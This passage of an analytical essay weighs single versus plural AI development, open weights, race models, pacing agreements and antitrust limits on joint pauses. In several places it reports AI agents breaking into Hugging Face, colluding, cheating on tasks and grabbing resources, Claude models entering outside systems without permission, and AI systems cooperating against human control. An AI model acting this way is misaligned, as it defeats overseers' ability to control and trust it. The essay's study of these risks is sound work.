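4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

Buterin's main objection is moral. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. One of them distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad causes, from asymmetric ones, such as reasoned debate, which favour people who are right. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, because it gives power to whoever holds it. Buterin therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both rest on the assumption that "we are the good guys" and so should go faster.

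Buterin also doubts that the plan would work. Several laboratories might each consider themselves the trustworthy one and treat a rival's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy and an ever narrower idea of whom to trust. Tan's race model gives some support for this, since developers in it hurry more if they think their own AGI would be safer. Buterin adds that leading laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth from AI focus on their own countries, and that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

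Plan C isn't Alexander's first choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with much of the post but noted that Alexander still supports a global pause. Alexander's defenders can also reply that the race will continue whether or not careful people take part, so the alternative to a careful leader may be a careless one. That gives an employee some reason not to resign, but it is a weaker justification for the final step, in which one company decides when the rest of the world gets superintelligence.

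Buterin prefers to spread defensive tools widely and is sympathetic to developers that publish their models' weights, because open models reduce dependence on a few companies. But publishing weights would also help attackers, and it can't be undone. He has only "medium confidence" in his argument.

### Would three projects be much safer than one?

Several companies can also hold too much power. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the fears of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks one to three companies could take over all the jobs while choosing their AI systems' values in secret. People who lose their livelihoods to AI may be no better off with three such companies than with one. Kokotajlo also thinks a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections undetected.

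A few projects could also collude. If three companies agreed to withhold their best models, outsiders would face something close to a single project. A government can also pressure several companies at once, as the federal government's other suppliers saw when it banned Anthropic's products. Still, more people could reveal a secret agreement among three companies than a secret held by one, and each company could gain by breaking the agreement. Three projects are therefore somewhat safer than one, but this protection depends on their having different owners and answering to different authorities.

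### Limits on a single project

Supporters of a single project can answer that institutions have restrained powerful bodies before, and that the project's charter could divide authority among a legislature, courts and outside inspectors, each with its own technical staff. The Pentagon case gives mixed evidence about the courts. One court blocked a punishment that it considered retaliation, while the other deferred to the defense secretary on national security. A national AI project would operate almost entirely in the field of national security, so judges might be least willing to intervene where the public most needed them to.

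Another safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic has written this rule into its published constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, and the rule applies even to requests from Anthropic. But the people it is meant to restrain can train a new version without it. The constitution also covers only general-access models, so a model built for soldiers might follow different instructions.

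Split custody would make it harder for one person to order such changes. Cryptographers can divide a key among several custodians so that a minimum number of them must act together to use it. Suppose the key unlocks a model's weights, and each custodian independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot and a 10% chance of obstructing legitimate use.

| Who must agree | Chance that plotters can use the model | Chance that obstruction blocks legitimate use |
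|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five custodians to agree is much safer than relying on one, but if all five had to agree, any one of them could stop the project. Most of the safety gained by having several custodians would disappear if all five answered to the same president. Buterin suggests storing parts of the weights in different jurisdictions, which would make the custodians more independent but could slow the model down.

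The organisation that manages the internet's domain names already uses a similar rule. At least three of seven appointed volunteers must take part before it can use the master key that authenticates those names. No frontier developer is publicly known to have divided its weights among independent institutions. A key controls only who can start a model, so the custodians would also need to monitor what people asked it to do and prevent anyone from copying the full weights while it was running.

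The United States requires two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile. This guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch. Most security inside AI companies likewise restricts employees more than the executives who set the rules. To restrain the head of a national AI project, Congress and the courts would need their own access to equally capable AI, and people able to use it, to check what the project told them. No government has yet given its legislature or courts such access.

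## Would many AI systems check one another, or multiply the ways to fail?

The case for many developers extends to the AI systems they build. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that people would be safer with many AI systems in wide use than with a few under tight control. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he regards concentrated power as the greatest danger from AI. He considers several closed companies much safer than a single laboratory, and thinks open weights add further protection.

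Naam expects rival developers to find faults in each other's systems. He also expects that defenders would have the same tools as attackers, and that no system could easily overpower all the rest. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* puts the burden of proof on people who favour a single ultra-powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have a better historical record, and that fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. One reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

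### Rivals as inspectors

Naam would like developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in mid-2025, when each tested the other's public models with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. Companies have good reason to look for such faults in a rival's products and little commercial reason to publicise their own.

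Suppose a model has a hidden fault, and each rival has a 50% chance of finding it. Four rivals searching independently would find it 94% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that all four have the same blind spots, and so do no better than one, the figure falls to 72%. Goel and colleagues found that real models share many mistakes, so checks by people, or by models of unusual design, may add more than another check by a similar model.

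Rivals can check only the systems they have access to. A company with a large lead is unlikely to let a competitor test its best unreleased model, although its own staff may already be using that model widely. A rival that finds a fault can publish it but can't make the developer fix it.

### The weakest link

Each additional developer may also be another source of catastrophe. If each of n developers has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−q)^n, the same formula as for parallel search. If q is 2%, the chance with ten developers is about 18% a year. Over ten years, it rises to about 87%, compared with 18% for one developer.

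Ten developers would together be as safe as one only if competition made each of them about ten times safer. The table shows how much safer each developer would have to become for the total risk to stay at 2%.

| Developers | Total yearly chance if each has 2% | Chance each would need for a 2% total | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | None |
| 2 | 4% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.67% | 66% |
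| 5 | 10% | 0.40% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.20% | 90% |

The reduction could come from rivals exposing faults early, or from their AI systems containing an accident after it starts. These protections would have to prevent about two in three catastrophes if there were three developers, and nine in ten if there were ten. Naam's argument is therefore easier to defend for a few developers than for many.

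The formula is misleading if merging developers changes q. A single project might have a higher q because it trained more powerful models or had fewer outside critics. If its chance of catastrophe were 6% a year, merging three developers with 2% each would not reduce the risk. But competition can also raise q. If racing doubled each developer's chance from 2% to 4%, the combined chance for ten developers would be 34% a year rather than 18%.

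Simply counting developers also ignores the differences between them. Suppose nine careful developers each independently have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 10.8%. Removing the careless developer would cut it to 0.9%, while removing all nine careful ones would cut it only to 10%. In this case, a regulator should worry much more about the worst developer than about the number of developers.

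For deliberate misuse, the number of people with access matters more than the number of companies. If ten million people could use a model without supervision, and each had a one in a billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk would be 1% per year, whether one company supplied the model or ten did. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that the danger would remain even if alignment worked perfectly, because an AI that obeys its owner will also obey a malicious owner.

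### Does equal access favour defenders?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They treat AI as a powerful but controllable technology, like electricity or the internet. In his slides on the subject, Narayanan summarised the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

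Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explains why they distrust attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Restrictions would therefore have to keep getting stricter, perhaps even limiting what researchers may publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail and leave society unprepared.

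Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. For years they have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. However, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

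Defenders have an advantage in software because a repair can protect every user who installs it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each AI search finds 90% of those that remain. Three rounds of searching and repair would leave an average of 0.1 flaws. But if attackers get the same AI before the repairs begin, they need to find only one useful flaw. Schools, hospitals and power grids are especially vulnerable because many lack the staff to install repairs quickly.

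Biological attacks are more worrying, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats them as the most concrete source of catastrophic risk. Nobody can update the human immune system as quickly as a web browser, and a single successful attack could spread by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Whether or not the attacker uses AI, governments can make these harder to get, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

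Persuasion may also favour attackers. A developer can train an AI to be persuasive by rewarding it whenever people come to agree with it. Training an AI to protect people's judgement is harder, because developers can't reliably measure whether someone changed their mind for good reasons. Equal access could therefore make people safer from hackers while leaving them more exposed to manipulation or disease.

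### Building defences first

Buterin, who criticised the plan for one careful developer to take the lead, has a programme for strengthening defence relative to attack. He introduced it in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He groups the defences into physical, biological, cyber and information defence.

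Buterin thinks freedom depends on defence being easy. When attack is easier, people live under constant threat, and someone can gain permanent power by offering to protect them. Giving everybody powerful AI without improving defences could therefore concentrate power, which decentralisation was supposed to prevent. He also thinks a central authority can itself be dangerous, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

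One of his examples is a future epidemic that people stop with air filters, cheap virus detectors and masks. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If filters cut transmission by 40%, that number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying at home cut the remaining transmission by 40%, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure has to work perfectly, and both work regardless of who made the pathogen or which AI helped them.

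The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. Many AI safety researchers told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, while new vaccines and secure computer systems could take decades. He accepted that slowing dangerous AI might be necessary, as well as speeding up defences. He suggested making people legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He also discussed an emergency cut in the world's computing power. But he regarded both measures as temporary, because a task that requires a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

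A short delay helps more if defenders use it. Suppose attackers gain a new hacking capability six months after defenders do. A software company that needs one month to repair its product will be ready in time, but a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment will be vulnerable for 18 months. Delaying the attackers by another six months would cut this to 12 months. Helping the hospital finish in one year would cut it to six, and doing both would eliminate it.

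Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most, so they would put most of the effort into faster repairs. But they admit that resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. Restricting a company is easier because the president can do it alone. Their plan depends on the government becoming more competent before dangerous capabilities spread. If that seems unlikely, a few months of delay become more valuable.

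### Open weights as a test case

Publishing a model's weights gives defenders the widest access to it, but also leaves its developer with the least control. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

In return, defenders can run an open model on their own computers without showing confidential code to a supplier, and nobody can cut off their access. Secure access has mattered more since the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreign nationals. A hospital outside the United States that used one of those models to protect its network would have lost it, but could have kept using an open model. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that the United States is falling behind on open weights while closed models face growing restrictions, and that both trends make a decentralised future less likely.

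Some of the best-documented misuse involves closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have seen what they were doing. Misuse of open models is harder to detect, so a count of reported cases can't show which kind of model criminals use more.

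Developers can test how dangerous an open model might become in the wrong hands. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of the company's "High" danger level, and was only slightly more capable in biology than open models already available. This is reassuring about that release, but less so about open weights in general, because a long series of releases can add a lot of danger even if each adds only a little. Open models have also become far more capable since then.

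There is good evidence that AI can help defenders, though it doesn't show that they need open weights. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams published their code for others to use, but relied heavily on closed models.

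Anthropic took a more restricted approach with Mythos. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the model had hacking abilities comparable to a nation state's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, since open models are only months behind.

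Releasing models to defenders first and more widely later would give defenders a head start without permanently reserving the best tools for a few. But somebody has to choose who gets early access, and the small hospitals that most need help are the least likely to be chosen. Staged release also doesn't settle whether the wider release should include the weights. Nobody has reliable counts of the attacks that open models have enabled or prevented, so that decision depends mostly on judgements about future models.

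### Could one system defeat the rest?

Naam says he would change his mind about plural AI if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Some prominent researchers already believe this. Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

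Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano also thinks people would have very little chance of controlling such a system, even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre.

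These estimates are judgements, and Naam has asked for stronger evidence than hypothetical scenarios. But conclusive evidence may not exist until somebody builds such a system. Demanding too much proof could allow an irreversible catastrophe, and demanding too little could give a small group permanent power over everyone else, so how much to require depends on which mistake would be worse.

Having several AI systems might help even if people couldn't control any one of them. In a conflict between two equally powerful systems, people could decide the outcome by supporting the one that treated them better. But the systems would have to be close in ability, and, as Bostrom warned, they might not be if AI improved very quickly.

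To check one another, the systems would also have to oppose each other. Two misaligned systems with different goals might still gain more by cooperating against human control than by exposing each other. Similar training could make cooperation easier, since each could predict what the other would do. But neither would have much reason to trust the other once people no longer threatened both, and developers could train their systems to report attempts at collusion.

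In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated against their developer's wishes. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign against building superintelligence, describe groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. They say the agents also chose leaders and put pressure on one another. Their account is dramatic, but the incident makes it hard to assume that AI systems will inform on each other. It is weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would collude, because these agents came from one company. Developers could test this by giving rival models opportunities to collude in secure settings before relying on them as inspectors.

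### Losing influence without an accident

People could also lose control of their future without any attack or accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, most production is done by people and for people, since about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

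Competition could break this link. A company that lets AI make its investment and purchasing decisions may act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human approval. Its rivals then have to do the same or lose business. Handing over control can be sensible for each company, even if everyone would prefer to stop. As AI companies grew richer, they could also use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make the process harder to reverse.

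People might not notice the change at first because they could still be getting richer. If the economy grew fivefold while the share paid to workers fell from 60% to 15%, workers' total income would rise by a quarter, but they would have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

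Mutual checking offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because every AI system might be doing exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual disempowerment as a danger with no single cause. On this analysis, much of the response would have to focus on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs, rather than on the models.

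The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes many ways for the trend to reinforce itself but none for people to slow or reverse it. He argues that people would respond to what they expected AI to do, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. People might organise, change laws or refuse to use the technology, possibly long before AI could replace them. He therefore expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth decline.

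Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate Jedlička's objection by arguing that AI would also weaken strikes and other forms of resistance. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but doesn't show that they would win. His objection is strongest if opposition grows early, while governments and companies still depend on human workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to doubt the scenario. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, while people remain in control and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI. The forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon surpass the limits Narayanan and Kapoor assume. If it is right, institutions would have much less time to adapt. But even slow adoption doesn't guarantee human control if companies that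 supervise their AI carefully keep losing business to companies that don't.

Centralised control would remove part of the danger, because an authority without competitors could keep people in charge of important decisions without losing business to a less cautious rival. But workers replaced by machines lose their bargaining power whether the machines belong to several companies or a single government.

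## Can rivals slow down together without a single controller?

In the race models discussed earlier, each developer chooses its level of caution once. Real companies watch each other for years, and one that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow. Knowing this, they might all keep to a safer pace without a merger or a regulator.

### When restraint pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. At every moment in their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk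 a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk increases the further above the threshold it is. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, companies that are level with each other follow the threshold upwards at speed g, and if one breaks away, the other races after it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither company can gain by departing from it while the other keeps to it. When the risk above the threshold is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only pacing is.

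The arithmetic is simplest if the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let a be the yearly growth in a company's profit from its own full-speed progress, and b the yearly loss from its rival's. Profits then grow by a − b a year if both companies race, and by g(a − b) if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers each company's yearly profit growth by (1 − g)(a − b) but removes the risk of disaster, so it is more profitable than racing when the yearly risk exceeds that amount. With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.1, the amount is 5%.

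This figure comes from comparing two payoffs and isn't the full equilibrium condition. When the risk is above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium because if one company speeds up, its rival immediately does too, so the first never builds a lead. Racing can also be an equilibrium. If a company expects its rival to race whatever happens, it loses (1 − g)a by slowing down, because its own profit grows more slowly while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches 15%.

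The table shows how much each pattern is worth to one company, in years of its starting profit, if companies discount future profits by 20% a year.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Either |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The middle row describes a more hopeful situation, in which each company would rather slow down if its rival does, and the obstacle is their lack of confidence in each other.

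A leader can test its rival's intentions by slowing down first. Suppose the yearly risk is 10%, and one company is at the threshold with a lead of half a year's full-speed progress. Racing on is worth 5.0 to it. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after a year. Slowing down is worth 6.1 if the rival then slows down too, and 4.8 if the rival keeps racing. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that the rival will do the same.

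Restraint becomes harder to arrange the longer companies delay it. If both companies are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety work catches up, and they bear the risk while they wait. With a yearly risk of 10%, pausing is better for them than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years. Faster safety research makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a yearly risk of 2% instead of 5%, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 6% instead of 15%.

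In the model, both companies still prefer to race when the yearly risk is 3%, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 26%. They race because they count only their own lost profits, while most of the victims would be other people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about those people would pace more readily. A bigger practical problem is that both companies in the model can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about how dangerous their AI models are, so one might consider its own speed safe while its rival considers it a breach.

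### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies can respond to each other only if they know what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a fixed lag between a company developing a model internally and releasing it. A company that secretly speeds up can use the lag to build a lead, and it keeps that lead even if its rival finds out and starts racing.

With the figures used above, the longest lag at which pacing still holds depends heavily on the yearly risk. It is about four months if the risk is 5.5%, eight months if it is 6%, and four years if it is 10%. Above 15%, pacing holds at any lag, because a company no longer gains by racing secretly, even with a head start. Openness about unreleased models therefore matters most when companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

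This version of the model assumes that a system creates profits and danger only after its release. Real systems have caused trouble before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models in test environments got into outside systems without permission. Secret progress is therefore more dangerous to everybody than the model implies. But a company that understood this would have less reason to cheat, because it would run the risk before it earned anything.

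### From OpenAI's charter to the White House

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would be closer to a voluntary merger than to pacing, since it would leave one fewer competitor. OpenAI is still competing, and it would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

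In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the companies weren't confident that others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could have used it well. He writes that studying the alignment of the weak models available then would have been like learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

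In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to support international work on technical and policy tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI does the work of AI researchers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The statement did not commit any company to using the tools.

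The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer made the idea more urgent. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, he gave the break-in as one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Anthropic could take only the first of his plan's three steps by itself, which was to admit embedded evaluators. It committed to doing so immediately and has since started working with them. The second step, common limits, requires its competitors to agree, and the third, global coordination, depends on other governments. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

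Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals on 12 September, the day Amodei published them, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Seventeen days later, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

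1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and none of its four layers limits the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar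 to embedded evaluators. However, a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally, which gives much less access than an employee has.

### What Anthropic's delay achieved

In November Anthropic slowed down alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams advancing AI capabilities to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

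Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run appears to have postponed the arrival of dangerous AI only slightly, although six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

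Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period between finishing a more capable model and using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
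|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the one being held back.

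Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two, but none of these measures comes close. Both sets of estimates rest on the same model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Even so, the six-week delay illustrates the problem with acting alone, because Anthropic gave up much of its lead and everyone else may have gained only a few days of extra safety.

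### When a joint pause breaks the law

American antitrust law may forbid competing AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as unlawful per se, meaning they won't consider any justification. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop and release products, so a court might put it in this category.

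The companies might lose even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. Losing would mean triple damages, and the case could last for years.

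The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
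| Each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court may find the agreement unlawful per se |
| A statute requires every company to stop at a set danger level | Largely gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

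The features that would make a pause reliable also make it risky under antitrust law. A firm commitment, a duty to notify competitors and a penalty for cheating are good evidence that an agreement exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company keeps to a slower pace because its rivals would retaliate if it didn't. Economists use the same mechanism to explain how price-fixing cartels survive. Antitrust lawyers therefore have good reason to be suspicious, even when the companies' motives are sincere.

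But the pacing in that model doesn't require the companies to promise each other anything. Each could slow down on its own, watch the others, and speed up if they did. Felstead's analysis suggests this would carry little antitrust risk as long as the companies really decided separately. They would still need to learn about each other's progress, and published reports would be a safer source than private meetings.

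On 18 September, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under antitrust law in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Much will depend on whether executives who publicly support the same proposal have thereby made an agreement. If the court thinks they may have, executives will be more reluctant to discuss pacing even in public.

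### What guidance or an exemption would change

Amodei foresaw this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government could do so in several ways, which would protect the companies to different degrees.

The weakest protection is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies. They could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason instead of treating it as unlawful per se. A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Guidance would make a federal case less likely but would not stop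 state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

Congress could also stop those suits by passing an exemption. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested modelling one on the exemption that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. But a joint slowdown restricts competition directly, unlike sharing a warning about hackers, so an exemption for pausing would need tighter conditions, such as a defined danger, an end date and outside supervision. Without them, companies could use the exemption to delay products that were merely expensive to develop.

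Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppressed competition. Another said guidance is easier to revise or withdraw than a statute as the technology changes. The group was small and hand-picked, and the Chamber represents businesses, but the contributors came from across the political spectrum. Lawyers also disagree about how much current law prevents. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and standards, which restrict output much less than a pause does.

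The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. The two requests aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a company might want permission to coordinate until binding rules exist. But the administration prefers that companies police themselves, and it can't easily expect them to do so jointly while leaving them open to lawsuits. The White House Accord doesn't solve this, because a voluntary promise gives a company less legal protection than a statutory duty.

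### Checking that everyone has slowed down

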